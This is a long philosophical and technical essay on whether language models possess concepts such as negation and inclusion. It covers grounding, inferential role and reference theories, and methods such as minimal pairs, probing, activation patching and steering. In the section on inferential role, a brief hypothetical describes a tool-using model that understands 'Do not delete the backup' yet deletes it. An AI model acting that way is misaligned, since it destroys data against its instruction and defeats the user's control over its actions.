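Stevan Harnad, in *The Symbol Grounding Problem* (1990), had already asked how symbols could mean something to the system that uses them, and not only to the people who read them. He imagined someone trying to learn Chinese from a Chinese–Chinese dictionary. This would be difficult for a person who already spoke another language. It would be impossible for someone learning a first language, because every entry explains unknown symbols with more unknown symbols.

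Harnad's solution is to attach some of the symbols to perception. A person who has seen many horses can judge how alike two of them look, and has also learned which features separate horses from mules and donkeys. The word *horse* gets its grounding from this learned detector, and *stripes* gets its grounding in the same way. Other words can then inherit grounding through definitions:

"zebra" = "horse" & "stripes"

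Someone who had seen horses and stripes, but never a zebra, could use this definition to recognise one on first meeting it.

Applied to language models, the argument is:

1. A symbol means something to a system only if the system can pick out what it stands for through perception, or can define it using symbols that it can pick out in this way.
2. A model trained only on text perceives nothing that its symbols stand for, so its definitions never reach a symbol of that kind.
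3. Therefore its symbols mean nothing to it.

In *Language writ large* (2025), Harnad admits that what ChatGPT can do surprised him, but he still holds that it does not understand, because it lacks this connection through the senses and movement.

The best reply is that a system can be connected to the world through other people's senses. Horses affect people, people write about horses, and their writing shapes the model. Millière and Buckner think this indirect causal link is arguably enough to carry information about the world. Harnad calls such verbal grounding parasitic on direct sensory grounding. The same is true of what someone knows about zebras only from reading, but that reader has seen horses, whereas other people did all the seeing for the model. The main dispute is whether the system that uses the symbols must also have done the seeing.

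### How far the argument reaches

The octopus argument applies most directly to the concept BIRD. Shown several objects, the octopus could not pick out the coconut, and it could not pick out a robin either. But nobody can pick out a *not* or an *all*, so a model's failure to do so isn't evidence that it lacks those concepts.

Harnad's scheme allows logical words to go without perceptual grounding. In *Content Words, Function Words, and LLM Analysis of Dictionaries*, he describes words such as *and* and *if* as having no referent, "just a syntactic use". His definition of *zebra* joins two grounded words with "&", which has no detector. In a note to the 1990 paper, he adds that the scheme also needs *not* and *all*, and he doesn't ground these in perception either. The definition of *zebra* therefore works only if logical words don't need detectors, and in that case his argument doesn't rule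 out that a model trained on text has them too.

A less direct version of the argument does apply to *not*. *Language writ large* argues that grounding also enables people to combine words into statements that are true or false. If a model's sentences are neither true nor false for it, *not* has no truth value to reverse. Bender and Koller's definition leads to a similar result because it requires the conventional meaning of "The rope is not wet" to be something people can test against the world.

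In both cases, though, *rope* and *wet* are the words that lack the connection. Once "The rope is wet" has conditions under which it is true, *not* needs no further connection to rope. A reader who doesn't know what a wug is can still tell that "The wug is daxy" and "The wug is not daxy" contradict each other. Harnad could answer that this reader learned about truth from sentences she does understand, and that a text-trained model has no such sentences to start from.

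How much could a learner get from the pattern alone? Suppose that it sees sentences coloured red or blue. One colour stands for true and the other for false, but it doesn't know which. It works out this table, where * is some unknown connecting word:

| p | q | not-p | p * q |
|---|---|---|---|
| red | red | blue | red |
| red | blue | blue | blue |
| blue | red | red | blue |
| blue | blue | red | blue |

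If red means true, * is AND, because the result is true only when both parts are true. If red means false, * is OR, because the result is false only when both parts are false. The column for *not* describes negation either way. ALL and SOME swap in the same way as AND and OR, since "all" requires every case to be true and "some" requires only one. A learner with only the pattern could therefore know the whole truth table for NOT and still be unable to tell ALL from SOME.

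The learner needs something to break the symmetry, but it doesn't need eyesight. People mostly assert what they take to be true, so a learner might guess that most sentences it meets unprompted are on the true side. This makes the objection more precise for *all* than for *not*, since the text must somehow indicate which side is truth.

The grounding argument is strong against a model's having the concepts ROBIN and BIRD, but much weaker against its having the concept of inclusion, the relation between them. A dictionary entry that describes a zebra as a striped horse places zebras among horses. A reader who had worked out how such entries are phrased could chart which categories include which without learning what any of the animals are.

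### Learning concepts from the roles of words

Defenders of language models can also reject the demand for a connection to things and appeal to inferential role instead. Millière and Buckner describe how Steven Piantadosi and Felix Hill did this in 2022, using a theory known as conceptual role semantics. Their argument comes to this:

1. A concept is the one it is because of its role among other concepts.
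2. People use their concepts when they write, so their texts are evidence of those roles.
3. The performance of language models suggests that they are learning the roles.
4. Therefore language models are acquiring the concepts.

Piantadosi and Hill support the first premise with the examples *justice* and *perpetual motion machine*. No perpetual motion machine exists, but the phrase is meaningful, and people understand it through its connections with ideas such as energy and friction.

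This approach suits logical words best. The rules for AND lead from sentences to other sentences, so a written argument can show them in full. A supporter can even define negation without mentioning truth, as the statement that is incompatible with p and follows from *every* statement incompatible with p. For example, "The soup is cold" and "The soup is lukewarm" are both incompatible with "The soup is hot", and "The soup is not hot" follows from each of them. "The soup is cold" does not follow from "The soup is lukewarm", so the definition distinguishes "not hot" from the opposite of "hot".

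The theory faces a problem with BIRD that philosophers call holism. If all of a concept's connections matter, any change of belief could change the concept. Someone who learned that birds descend from dinosaurs would replace one concept with another, and hardly any two people would share the concept BIRD. If only some connections matter, the theory's defenders have to specify which ones. Being an animal may be among them, but flying cannot be, because penguins are birds.

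*Do Large Language Models Advocate for Inferentialism?* (2024) applies Brandom's version of the theory, which explains meaning through a community's norms of inference rather than through representations of the world. Arai and Tsugawa reject the more common view that a sentence's meaning is the conditions under which it is true. They argue that truth for a language model is relative to its training data, so this view would make the model's output meaningless, which they find counterintuitive. Bender and Koller accept almost exactly that conclusion, so this argument won't persuade them.

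Brandom's theory also needs a difference between correct and incorrect moves, not just between common and rare ones. Arai and Tsugawa look for it in training on human rankings. In the usual method, a second network learns to give each response a score, r. For a response that people preferred and one that they rejected, the training penalty is

−ln σ(r_preferred − r_rejected), where σ(x) = 1/(1 + e^(−x)).

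The penalty is about 0.13 if the preferred response scores 2 points higher and about 2.13 if it scores 2 points lower. The language model then learns to produce responses that score well.

This does introduce a standard, but the standard is approval, and a reader may prefer a fluent answer that contains a bad inference to a clumsy one that is valid. The proposal also provides no standard for base models, which have had no such training, so it doesn't show that text alone is enough. Arai and Tsugawa acknowledge significant tensions between Brandom's theory and the numerical processing inside models. They also leave open whether models have mental content, so their proposal is more a theory of what the output means than a claim that models possess concepts.

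The most serious objection is that a concept's role may include more than inference. In Ned Block's 1986 version, the role also runs from perception to thought and from thought to action. Someone who accepts "The ice is not safe" draws conclusions from it and stays off the ice. Millière and Buckner point out that language models do not straightforwardly have senses or behaviour. They also consider it unclear whether the correlations a model learns amount to inferential roles or only simulate them. Block was unsure whether a concept's role is its content or only helps determine it.

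The objection has more force against BIRD than against NOT. Recognising birds is a large part of what most people do with the concept BIRD, whereas people use *not* mostly to get from one thought to another. But action matters to negation too. Developers now connect language models to tools, and a model that can delete files may receive the instruction "Do not delete the backup". If it correctly infers that deleting the backup would break the instruction and then deletes it anyway, it can reason with *not* but has failed to act accordingly. A person might do the same out of carelessness, so a single case would prove little.

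### Words inherited from other speakers

The other defence of text-trained models is that words must refer to things, but each speaker doesn't have to connect the words to those things personally. It relies on a theory of reference from Saul Kripke and Hilary Putnam. Somebody introduces a name for a thing or kind, other people pick the name up, and each later use refers to the original thing or kind through this chain. Speakers can therefore refer to something they know almost nothing about. A person who has overheard the word *tanager* and supposes that tanagers are fish is still referring to tanagers, which are birds, and has a false belief about them.

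Matthew Mandelkern and Tal Linzen applied the theory to language models in 2024. As Millière and Buckner report it, the argument has these steps:

1. A word can refer through a chain of past uses, even when the speaker is ignorant or mistaken about the thing.
2. The texts that models learn from are full of words with such chains.
3. A language model may count as a member of the community that uses those words.
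4. If it does, its words can refer to things in the world.

Kripke supplied the standard objection to step 3. He required that a speaker who picks up a name intend to use it for the same thing as the person it came from, and it's unclear whether a language model can intend anything. Koch (2025), whom Millière and Buckner discuss, answers that models are built to continue the patterns of past usage, and that this design secures the continuity that Kripke needed intentions for. Pepp (2025) drops the requirement and allows that mechanical repetition can pass on reference.

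New names are harder to explain this way. Lederman and Mahowald (2024) noticed that models appear to name things they have just made, such as the parts of a picture drawn with keyboard characters. No earlier speaker used those names for those parts, so there is no chain to inherit. Lederman and Mahowald suggest that models might have the necessary intentions after all, if attributing beliefs and intentions to them gives the most workable explanation of their behaviour.

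Inherited reference works well for category words, since it connects *robin* to robins even if the model has never observed one. It explains little about *not*, because nobody ever pointed to negation and named it. A defender can say that *not* in a model's output has its ordinary English meaning because the model's usage follows that of English speakers. But that claim is about the word and doesn't show that the model has the concept, since a parrot's *not* might have its ordinary meaning for the same reason.

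People can also use a category word to refer without showing that they have the concept. Someone who thinks tanagers are fish still refers to tanagers, but would fail any test on which category includes them. If mechanical repetition is enough for reference, then reference is too easily achieved to establish possession. Inherited reference answers the objection that a model's words are about nothing, but leaves open whether the model has the concept BIRD or only produces a word that speakers have already connected to birds.

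### Something partial or unlike ours

Both sides so far assume that the source of a model's words could settle whether it has concepts. *How would we know if a machine "has concepts"?* (2026), a talk posted without peer review, starts instead from what models get right and wrong. It proposes testing machines with the methods researchers have long used to judge what infants, animals and patients with brain injuries understand. Its central claim is that current models succeed and fail in patterns unlike those of any naturally intelligent system.

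With one further premise, the claim becomes an argument for an intermediate answer:

1. In people, the abilities that go with a concept usually come together. Someone who reasons well with *not* can also follow a negative instruction and notice having misread one.
2. Models have some of these abilities without the others, in combinations not found in natural creatures.
3. Therefore neither "has the concept" nor "lacks the concept" describes them well.

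The speaker draws a somewhat different conclusion, that these patterns reveal aspects of human thinking that may be essential to what we mean by "concept". If those aspects are essential and models lack them, then models lack concepts, and the talk supports the sceptics. The talk supports the intermediate answer only if a system can have part of a concept.

Research on the internal states of models gives that possibility some support. *Does ChatGPT Have a Mind?* (Goldstein and Levinstein 2026) argues that language models meet the main conditions philosophers have set for representing the world: their internal states carry information, affect what the models produce, support reasoning, mirror the structure of what they represent and result from a process of selection. Goldstein and Levinstein are much less sure that models have the stable, goal-directed dispositions to act that beliefs and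 desires require. They find models' behaviour in games suggestive but not decisive. On their account, a model may represent the world without having those dispositions.

One of their examples is Othello-GPT, a small language model that researchers trained on lists of moves from the board game Othello, without the rules or a picture of the board. A probe, a simple classifier that reads information from a model's internal activity, classified each square as black, white or empty with an error rate of 1.7%. Other researchers then altered the activity that represented a square, and the model's next move changed to one that was legal on the altered board. The model was evidently using something like a map of the board.

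However, Millière and Buckner describe later work, from 2024, suggesting that Othello-GPT works out the board using many local rules, some of which conflict, rather than a single consistent method. Together, these rules usually give the right result. In 2026, researchers still disagreed about whether ordinary language models use similar maps of the real world.

A model could handle negation in the same way. It might have one rule for *not* before an adjective, another for *never*, another for *nobody*, and a few more for common double negatives. It would sort most sentences correctly, and altering the activity behind one rule would change its answers as predicted. But it would have no general rule for negation, and it might go wrong when two rules applied to the same unusual sentence. Someone who requires only reliable sorting would credit it with the concept, but Peacocke would not, because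 its inferences would depend on the wording rather than on a shared logical form. The Othello case shows that a network can get good results without a single general method, but it doesn't show that language models treat *not* this way.

Defenders of full possession reply that people's reasoning is uneven too. People accept invalid arguments more readily when the conclusion is believable, and Millière and Buckner cite a 2024 study by Lampinen and colleagues that found the same tendency in language models. If people can have logical concepts despite this tendency, the tendency alone doesn't show that models lack them. Supporters of the intermediate answer therefore have to point to failures that people don't share, such as defining a concept correctly and then misapplying it in ways no person would, which some researchers call Potemkin understanding.

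The intermediate answer also risks fitting any result, since every model gets some things right and some wrong. It makes a definite claim only when its supporters say which part of a concept is present and which is missing. For example, an experiment could refute the claim that a model has many local rules for *not* but no general one.

### What evidence can settle and what it can't

The disagreement is partly about facts, which researchers can investigate:

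- **What text contains.** Bender and Koller think that forms alone lack the information needed to learn meanings. Defenders of conceptual roles think that text has enough, which for these concepts includes enough to separate *not* from the opposite and inclusion from similarity.
- **How models infer.** If models have learned the roles, they should draw the right inferences about unfamiliar subjects, including in cases where a neighbouring concept gives a different answer. If they have only habits of word use, they should fail more often in those cases.
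- **How models work inside.** A single mechanism for many forms of negation would favour full possession. A collection of local rules would favour the intermediate answer.
- **Whether inference guides action.** Block's objection weakens if models that control tools act on what they have inferred from *not* and *all*.
- **Whether their errors are like ours.** The intermediate answer needs failures that differ in kind from those of people who are tired, hurried or misled by a believable conclusion.

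Some of the dispute would remain even if everyone agreed on these points. Suppose a model trained only on text passed every contrast test and had a single mechanism for negation. Harnad would still say that it doesn't understand, because it has never sensed anything its words refer to. Bender and Koller considered a similar case in 2020. They wrote that if systems trained on separate texts in two languages learned to translate as well as systems trained on matched translations, this would seem to contradict their conclusion. But they suggested that the result might instead show, surprisingly, that accurate translation doesn't require understanding.

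Even if the model failed every test of inclusion, a defender of inherited reference could still maintain that its word *robin* refers to robins, just as *tanager* refers to tanagers for the person who thinks that they are fish. Experiments also couldn't decide whether a large enough collection of local rules amounts to having the concept NOT, or whether human approval can stand in for a norm of correct inference, because these are disagreements about what possessing a concept requires. Goldstein and Levinstein mention the possibility that models differ so much from familiar minds that our existing mental concepts give no determinate answer about them. People would then have to decide how to revise those concepts.

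## How behaviour and internal states are tested

Researchers can study language models in ways they can't study toddlers or apes. They can see the probability a model assigned to each answer it didn't give, and they can record or change any number inside the network while it runs. Companies often withhold this access for their strongest models, so many of the detailed results come from smaller models that anyone can download.

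### Scoring a minimal pair

A minimal pair is two sentences that differ only in the feature under test, such as "Every child has studied" and "Every child have studied". Without asking the model a question, the examiner computes the probability it assigns to each sentence and marks the item correct if the acceptable sentence is more probable.

The probability of a sentence is the product of the probabilities of its tokens, each given the tokens before it. These products become very small, so researchers add logarithms instead:

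log P(sentence) = log P(token_1) + log P(token_2 | token_1) + …

Whatever comes before the point where the two sentences diverge contributes equally to both sums and cancels out. If only the last word differs, the comparison comes down to that word. Here is an example with invented figures, where the last word is either *dog* or *frog*:

| Text so far | P(dog) | P(frog) | ln P(dog) − ln P(frog) |
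|---|---|---|---|
| An animal that is an amphibian is a | 0.002 | 0.40 | −5.3 |
| An animal that is not an amphibian is a | 0.05 | 0.10 | −0.7 |

This imaginary model gets the first item right. It gets the second wrong, because *frog* is still twice as probable as *dog*.

A sentence's probability reflects how expected it is, which can differ from whether it is true. For example, "A robin is not a bicycle" is true, but hardly anyone would write it. Test writers therefore need a context that determines which of two continuations is correct, and the two should be about equally likely without that context.

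### Accuracy and sensitivity

In *How Language Models Process Negation*, Zhou, Zhou and colleagues (2026) scored items like these for accuracy and sensitivity. Accuracy is the share of prompts on which the right answer is more probable than the wrong one. Sensitivity is the share of pairs in which adding the negation shifts the probabilities towards the right answer for the negated prompt, even if that answer remains less probable than the other. In the table above, the difference rises from −5.3 to −0.7 but stays negative, so the model is sensitive to *not* but inaccurate.

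Zhou and colleagues tested six open models on 648 items built from 162 questions. Accuracy was 92–97% on items without negation and 45–58% on items with it, where guessing would score 50%. Sensitivity was 95–98%. On these prompts, the word *not* does affect the models, contrary to one explanation of the Madrid error.

Sensitivity compares the same two answers in both prompts, so it also removes the advantage that a common word has over a rare one. But it is a weak test. If *not* merely made the model less certain of everything, *frog*'s lead over *dog* would shrink and the item would still count as sensitive. Inserting another word, such as *usually*, would show whether *not* has any further effect.

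### Asking the model

An examiner can also test a model by asking it questions. In forced choice, the examiner gives the model two sentences and asks which is better. In a yes/no test, the examiner gives it one sentence and asks whether that sentence is acceptable or true. In free generation, the model writes its own answer, which a person or another model then grades. Free generation is closest to ordinary use, and it works even when a company releases only the model's text output.

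Forced choice needs a correction because models may favour whichever option comes first. *Prompts and probabilities in the linguistic assessment of language models* (Pasternak, 2026) ran each item in both orders and summed the log-probabilities of the right answers and of the wrong answers. Suppose a model gives "A" a probability of 0.9 when A is right and 0.6 when B is right. The right answers sum to ln 0.9 + ln 0.4 ≈ −1.0 and the wrong ones to ln 0.1 + ln 0.6 ≈ −2.8, so the item counts as correct. Yet the model preferred "A" both times, so a user who asked in the second order would have got the wrong answer.

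Asking a language model about a sentence can give different results from measuring the probability it assigns to that sentence. Hu and Levy (2023), in *Prompting is not a substitute for probability measurements in large language models*, compared sentence probabilities with three ways of asking, using six models. One task had 395 pairs such as "The archer released the arrow" and "The archer released the interview". Across four tasks, the probabilities nearly always gave the better score. The models' answers also matched the probabilities less closely as the question moved further from predicting the next word.

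Hu and Levy's explanation is that answering a question takes more than the knowledge being tested. The model must also interpret the question, apply what it has learned to a quoted sentence and report the result. It can go wrong at any of these steps, so a wrong answer is not conclusive evidence that it lacks the knowledge. They suggest treating the probabilities a model assigns as its competence, meaning what it is able to do because of what it has learned, and its answers to prompts as its performance, meaning what it does on a given occasion.

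The linguist Roni Katzir argued that this distinction does not apply to language models. A tired person may recover from a slip if given more time, but a network always carries out the same computation on the same text, so its errors show what it has failed to learn. Hu and Levy point out that models often correct their errors when the prompt includes examples or lets them write out their reasoning. Many recent models routinely write out their reasoning, so extra time does help them. Katzir could reply that the written reasoning is new input, and that each prediction still reflects only what the network has learned.

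Recent results also weaken the case that probabilities are the better measure. Pasternak tested 17 open models on 282 sentence pairs about where stress falls. For example, "Phil gave a book to the SENATOR" is a natural reply to "Who did Phil give a book to?", while "Phil gave a BOOK to the senator" is odd. Comparing the two sentences' probabilities beat chance in every model, and small models did badly when asked to choose between the sentences. But some larger models did much better when asked to choose than when their probabilities were compared, and the best reached 95.3%. Pasternak thinks this is because models rarely produce capitals or boldface unprompted, so both sentences are improbable and comparing them is unreliable.

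Song, Hu and Mahowald (2025), in *Language Models Fail to Introspect About Their Knowledge of Language*, tested whether a model's answers reveal its own probabilities. If so, the answers should predict that model's probabilities better than they predict those of a nearly identical model. They found no evidence of this in 21 open models, although asking the models and measuring their probabilities both gave accurate results. Perhaps a model answers questions about language from something like textbook knowledge. Pasternak suggests instead that probabilities test production and questions test comprehension, in which case a thorough test of *not* needs both.

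### Invented words

A model may complete "Robins have" with "hearts" because that fact appeared in its training data, without inferring it from the fact that robins are birds. Invented words such as *wug* and *dax* prevent the model from relying on remembered facts.

A model could still give the right answer without using inclusion. Given "All wugs are daxes" and "All daxes have feps", a model that only associated the three invented words because they occur close together would accept "All wugs have feps". A contrasting item gives "All wugs are daxes" and "All wugs have feps", and asks whether all daxes have feps. This does not follow, but a model relying on association would accept it because the same three words occur together. Invented words prevent a model from relying on remembered facts, but the examiner still has to design items that distinguish inclusion from neighbouring concepts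 such as association.

Failure with invented words is harder to interpret. Pasternak repeated the stress test with random symbols in place of capitals and boldface, as in "Lucy only $:#swam#:$ yesterday". Accuracy generally fell, though the task was the same and results based on probabilities were still above chance in every model. Strange-looking text can therefore lower scores by itself, so examiners should also test the model on matching items with familiar words.

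### Reading a model's internal state

The list of numbers that a network holds for a token at each layer, h, is often several thousand long. A probe, like the one that read the board in Othello-GPT, learns to read some property off this list. Hewitt and Liang (2019), in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, give the formula for a linear probe:

P(label | h) = softmax(Ah + b)

Each row of A holds the weights for one label. Multiplying the row by h and adding a number from b gives that label a score, and softmax turns the scores into probabilities that sum to 1. A researcher runs labelled sentences through the model, records h for each, and adjusts A and b, but not the model, until the probe predicts the labels. The researcher then tests the probe on new sentences.

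If a probe can tell negated statements from affirmative ones, the internal state h contains enough information to distinguish them. But the probe may have learned the distinction itself during training. Hewitt and Liang invented control tasks to check for this. They trained probes to identify parts of speech, such as noun and verb, from the internal states of ELMo, a 2018 language model. They then gave every word in the vocabulary a random part of speech and trained the same kinds of probe on those labels. A probe can learn random labels only by memorising each word's label.

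| Probe | Real parts of speech | Random labels | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 97.2% | 71.2% | 26.0 |
| Small neural network | 97.3% | 92.8% | 4.5 |

The two probes were almost equally accurate on the real task. But the neural network learned the random labels nearly as well as the real ones, so its 97.3% accuracy is weak evidence about what ELMo represents.

Control tasks, which test whether a probe can learn a random label for each word, have been criticised. *Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure* (2020) objects that they test memorisation and don't resemble language, because each word's random label never changes, whereas its part of speech can (*love* is sometimes a noun and sometimes a verb). *Probing via Prompting* (2022) describes a probe that ranked as the least selective on the control task, although the paper's other tests indicated the opposite. It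 questions the assumption that a model's internal state can't contain information about random labels. The state usually identifies the word, and the word determines the label.

A probe for negation trained on sentences such as "The soup is hot" and "The soup is not hot" could score perfectly by detecting the word *not*. Testing it on sentences with *nobody* or a double negative would show whether it detects anything more general.

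Even if a probe finds information in a model, the model may not use it. Ravichander, Belinkov and Hovy (2020), in *Probing the Probing Paradigm*, trained networks to judge whether one sentence follows from another, using only sentences in the past tense, so tense could not help with the task. Probes still recovered the tense of new sentences 78–83% of the time, compared with 80–83% for networks trained on mixed tenses and 50% for guessing. Much of this information came from the networks' pretrained word representations. Without these, the score fell to 61–63%, still above chance.

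These were small networks of an older design, but recent models also contain information that they make little use of. *Capacity, Responsiveness and Alignment* (2026) reports that probes pick up patterns that predict a concept but have little effect on what the model does.

### Changing a model's internal state

A causal intervention changes part of the internal state and checks whether the output changes as predicted. In patching, the researcher copies activations from one run of the model into another. Heimersheim and Nanda (2024), in *How to use and interpret activation patching*, give this example:

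1. Run the model on "The Louvre is in" and save its activations.
2. Run it on "The Colosseum is in", replacing one chosen set of activations with the saved ones.
3. See whether "Paris" becomes more probable and "Rome" less so.

If it does, those activations carry information about which landmark the sentence mentions. They may not carry information about the sentence being in English or about a place, because both prompts share those features. To study negation, a researcher would choose prompts that differ only in whether they contain *not*.

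Patching can test whether a component is sufficient for some behaviour or whether it is necessary, and a component can be one without being the other. Suppose component C responds only when A and B are both working. If both are broken, repairing A alone doesn't restore C's response, but if both are working, breaking A alone stops it. If C instead needs only one of them, repairing A alone restores the response, and breaking A alone has no effect. A researcher who ran only one of these tests could wrongly conclude that A didn't matter.

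Ablation removes a component's contribution by setting its activations to zero or to their average. If the behaviour stops, the component was necessary in that setting. The component may still matter if the behaviour continues, because other components can take over its function. Heimersheim and Nanda mention a case where backup components compensated for about 70% of what was lost.

The results also depend on the researcher's choices. Zhang and Nanda (2023), in *Towards Best Practices of Activation Patching in Language Models*, found that changing the measure of success or the way the input is disrupted could lead to different conclusions about the same model. Heimersheim and Nanda add that results hold only for the kinds of prompt tested. For example, a component that helps process *is not* might play no role in processing *never*.

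Steering adds a direction to the activations to push the model towards a concept. Sadeghi and Becker (2026), in *Do Probing and Steering Favor the Same Directions*, use this formula:

new h = h + a‖h‖w

Here w is the direction, ‖h‖ is the length of h, and a sets the strength of the push. A common choice for w is the mean difference, which is the average h for texts that have the property minus the average for texts that lack it.

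The best direction for detecting a concept may not be the best one for steering. Suppose a model's internal state h consists of two numbers, each on average 1 higher in negated sentences than in affirmative ones. The first has a variance of 4 from sentence to sentence, and the second has a variance of 0.25. If they vary independently, the best linear detector divides each difference by its variance, giving weights of 0.25 and 4. The detector depends almost entirely on the second number, but turning the average affirmative state into the average negated one requires raising both by 1.

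Sadeghi and Becker tested truthfulness and sentiment in three open models and found that the best direction for probing a concept was usually not the best for steering the model. In 59 of 60 combinations of model, concept and layer, the best steering direction was closer to the mean difference than the best probe was. They did not test negation, but their result is a reason not to assume that a good probe for *not* identifies what the model uses.

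A successful intervention can also mislead. Grant, Han and colleagues (2025) show in *Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks* that common methods put networks into states they don't reach on their own. Suppose a network's normal states all lie on or inside a circle of radius 1 centred at (0, 0). The points (1, 0) and (0, 1) are both on the circle, but combining the first coordinate of (1, 0) with the second coordinate of (0, 1) gives (1, 1), which is outside it, about 1.41 from the centre.

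An intervention can put a network into an internal state that it would not reach by itself. Grant and colleagues stress that how much this matters depends on what the researcher is claiming. It can be harmless, for instance when the difference doesn't affect the rest of the network. But it can also activate a pathway that the network never normally uses and still produce the behaviour that the researcher predicted. *Right Answer, Wrong Mechanism* (2026) points out that in a real network nobody knows independently which interventions succeeded for the right reason. A successful intervention therefore shows that a component can produce the behaviour. To show that it normally does so, researchers also need evidence that the model could have reached the altered state by itself.

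### Fodor's criteria as tests

Lovering and Pavlick (2022), in *Unit Testing for Concepts in Neural Networks*, combined several of these methods to test conditions Fodor set for concepts. They studied five image-recognition networks, three already trained on large image collections. The pictures belonged to 18 classes with invented names such as *dax* and *blick*. Each class combined a layout, a shape and a type of outline. A dax, for example, was anything horizontal, oval and smooth. A simple classifier used each network's internal state to name a picture's class.

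| Test | Procedure | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Grounding | Change one visual feature and see whether the label changes correctly | About 98% of labels correct |
| Shared type | Train a probe for a feature such as "vertical" on some classes and try it on others | Good after varied training, about 75% after training on one class per feature |
| Modularity | Remove layout from the internal state and see whether probes can still read shape and outline | Largely passed |
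| Causal role | Remove layout and see whether the labels stop depending on it | All five networks failed |

In the causal test, the labels still reflected layout far more often than chance, even though the probes could no longer detect it. The classifier may have relied on a different part of the internal state than the probes did. The removal method may also have been at fault, since it could erase only information that a linear classifier can read. Erasing more information damaged all the features, including those meant to be kept. Lovering and Pavlick concluded that they couldn't tell whether the failure was due to the networks or the method.

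Their study was an early attempt that used small networks and simple concepts. A dax is a conjunction of three visible features, and nothing in the experiment required negation. Researchers have since run causal tests on language models, including Zhou and colleagues' interventions on negation.

### Which method addresses which criterion

| Method | Criterion it can address | What success with *not* would look like |
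|---|---|---|
| Minimal pairs, forced choice, yes/no questions | Sorting | Correct judgements of new statements, including those on which "not hot" and "cold" differ |
| Free generation over a conversation | Self-correction | Noticing a misread *not* without a hint, and doing better afterwards |
| Arguments with invented words | Inference and recombination | Accepting valid conclusions and rejecting invalid ones, whatever the words |
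| Probes | None by themselves | Finding a place to intervene |
| Patching, ablation, steering | The internal side of inference and recombination, and part of Fodor's criterion | One internal change that reverses judgements on many subjects |

A researcher could copy the activations for *not* from a sentence about soup into one about robins, and test whether the model reverses its judgement of whether the robin sentence is true. If it did, and the same activations had the same effect in sentences about numbers and kings, that would be evidence that the model met both Peacocke's requirement about form and Evans's requirement of separate abilities.

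Fodor would also want to know whether the activations are *about* negation, and an intervention can show only that they cause the right judgements.

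## Whether models tell negation from its neighbours

A language model can respond to *not* in every sentence without negating anything. It might, for example, treat *not X* as the opposite of X, or as something else of the same kind, and many ordinary sentences would not reveal the difference.

| What the system does with *not* | Where this gives the right answer | What exposes it |
|---|---|---|
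| Ignores it | "It is not the case that robins are not birds" | "Whales are not mammals", which it would call true |
| Switches to the opposite | "The number is not odd, so it is even" | "The soup is not hot, so it is cold", which doesn't follow |
| Switches to another member of the same category | "What is not the capital of Spain?" "Paris" | "She was not born in France, so she was born in Italy", which doesn't follow |
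| Takes it as a sign that the sentence is false | "Robins are not birds" | "Whales are not fish", which is true |
| Negates every part | Denying "Ann or Ben came", which means that neither came | "Ann and Ben did not both come", which allows that one of them did |
| Negates the wrong part | Sentences with only one clause | Denying "The man who owns the car is my neighbour", which doesn't mean that a man without the car is |

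A model can pass a double negation test without having the concept of negation. A model that ignores *not* passes because two negations cancel out. A model that treats *not* as a switch to the opposite also passes, since two switches turn *hot* into *cold* and back into *hot*. The test mainly catches models that take *not* as a sign of falsehood. Ruling out the other neighbours requires other kinds of sentence, with each kind scored separately.

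*Not* has a second accepted meaning. If a timetable lists no train at 3 a.m., a traveller concludes that there isn't one. Some programming languages work the same way and count "not p" as true when the program can't derive p. *Not What You Meant* (2026) describes a test in which the right answer depends on which formal meaning of negation the prompt specifies. A model that treats unstated claims as false may therefore be following a convention that suits complete lists, such as timetables, but not descriptions that leave things out.

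### Filling in the blank

Early tests used BERT, a Google model from 2018, and similar models, which learn to fill in a hidden word from the words on both sides. Allyson Ettinger's *What BERT Is Not* (2020) and Nora Kassner and Hinrich Schütze's *Negated and Misprimed Probes for Pretrained Language Models* (2020) tested such models on factual statements with a word missing. Kassner and Schütze took statements from an existing collection and negated them, changing "A bird can ___" to "A bird cannot ___", where "fly" is no longer right. Both studies found that the models often completed the negated statements incorrectly.

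Jang, Mtumbuka and Lukasiewicz (2022), in *Beyond Distributional Hypothesis*, built a similar test with 3,360 statements. For each one they listed answers that the negation makes wrong, such as *medicine*, *drug* and *painkiller* for "Ibuprofen isn't a kind of ___". They left out types of statement that can be true at the same time as their negated versions, such as "Some adults are immature". The table shows how often a model's first choice was on the list of wrong answers.

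| Model | Smaller version | Larger version |
|---|---|---|
| BERT | 9.6% | 13.3% |
| RoBERTa | 11.5% | 15.7% |
| ALBERT | 4.2% | 9.2% |

The other answers were not necessarily right, because no list can include every wrong answer. The figures also don't prove that the larger models were worse with *not*. A small model that hasn't learned that ibuprofen is a medicine won't answer "medicine" even if it ignores the *not*, so learning more facts can raise a model's error rate.

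A fairer test negates questions that the model already answers correctly. *Semantic Inversion, Identical Replies* (2025) focuses on cases where the model then fails, which it calls negation blindness. Recent models still fail in this way, as the Madrid error illustrates.

Fill-in tests can catch a model that ignores *not*, but they catch little else. After "Ibuprofen isn't a kind of", *vegetable* and *bicycle* are both correct, so a model could pass by naming another category at random.

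Jang and colleagues also had the models complete sentences like "Happy is the antonym of ___". The models' first choice was a known wrong answer 41.9% of the time, compared with 1.4% for synonyms. Often they repeated the word in the prompt. If these models could not produce opposites, they were probably not treating *not* as "the opposite of" either. But perhaps they failed only because the word *antonym* is much rarer than *not*.

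Reto Gubelmann and Siegfried Handschuh, in *Context Matters* (2022), judged models of this generation more favourably. They used minimal pairs that varied sentence structure, gender, profession and first name in a controlled way. As Truong, Baldwin and colleagues (2023) report in *Language models are not naysayers*, Gubelmann and Handschuh concluded that the models were sensitive to negation and that the difficulty lay more in the context the tasks supplied. That is plausible, because people normally deny things that somebody might have believed. The prompt "A robin is not a" gives no hint of what that belief might be, so a model has little to go on except the words that usually accompany *robin*. A model can still be sensitive to negation without being accurate, as Zhou and colleagues' results for newer models showed.

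Also in 2022, Abhilasha Ravichander, Matt Gardner and Ana Marasović released *CondaQA*, a reading test about what the negations in a passage imply. Truong and colleagues report that the best models scored well below people. A model would do badly if it ignored *not*, was wrong about how much of the sentence *not* applied to, or failed to follow the passage, and a low total score doesn't show which of these happened.

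### Larger models and instruction training

By 2023 many researchers expected problems like these to shrink as models grew. Truong and colleagues tested this with six sets of negation questions and models of very different sizes. On the ibuprofen-style questions, the smallest GPT-Neo model, with 125 million parameters, made fewer errors than related models with up to 6 billion.

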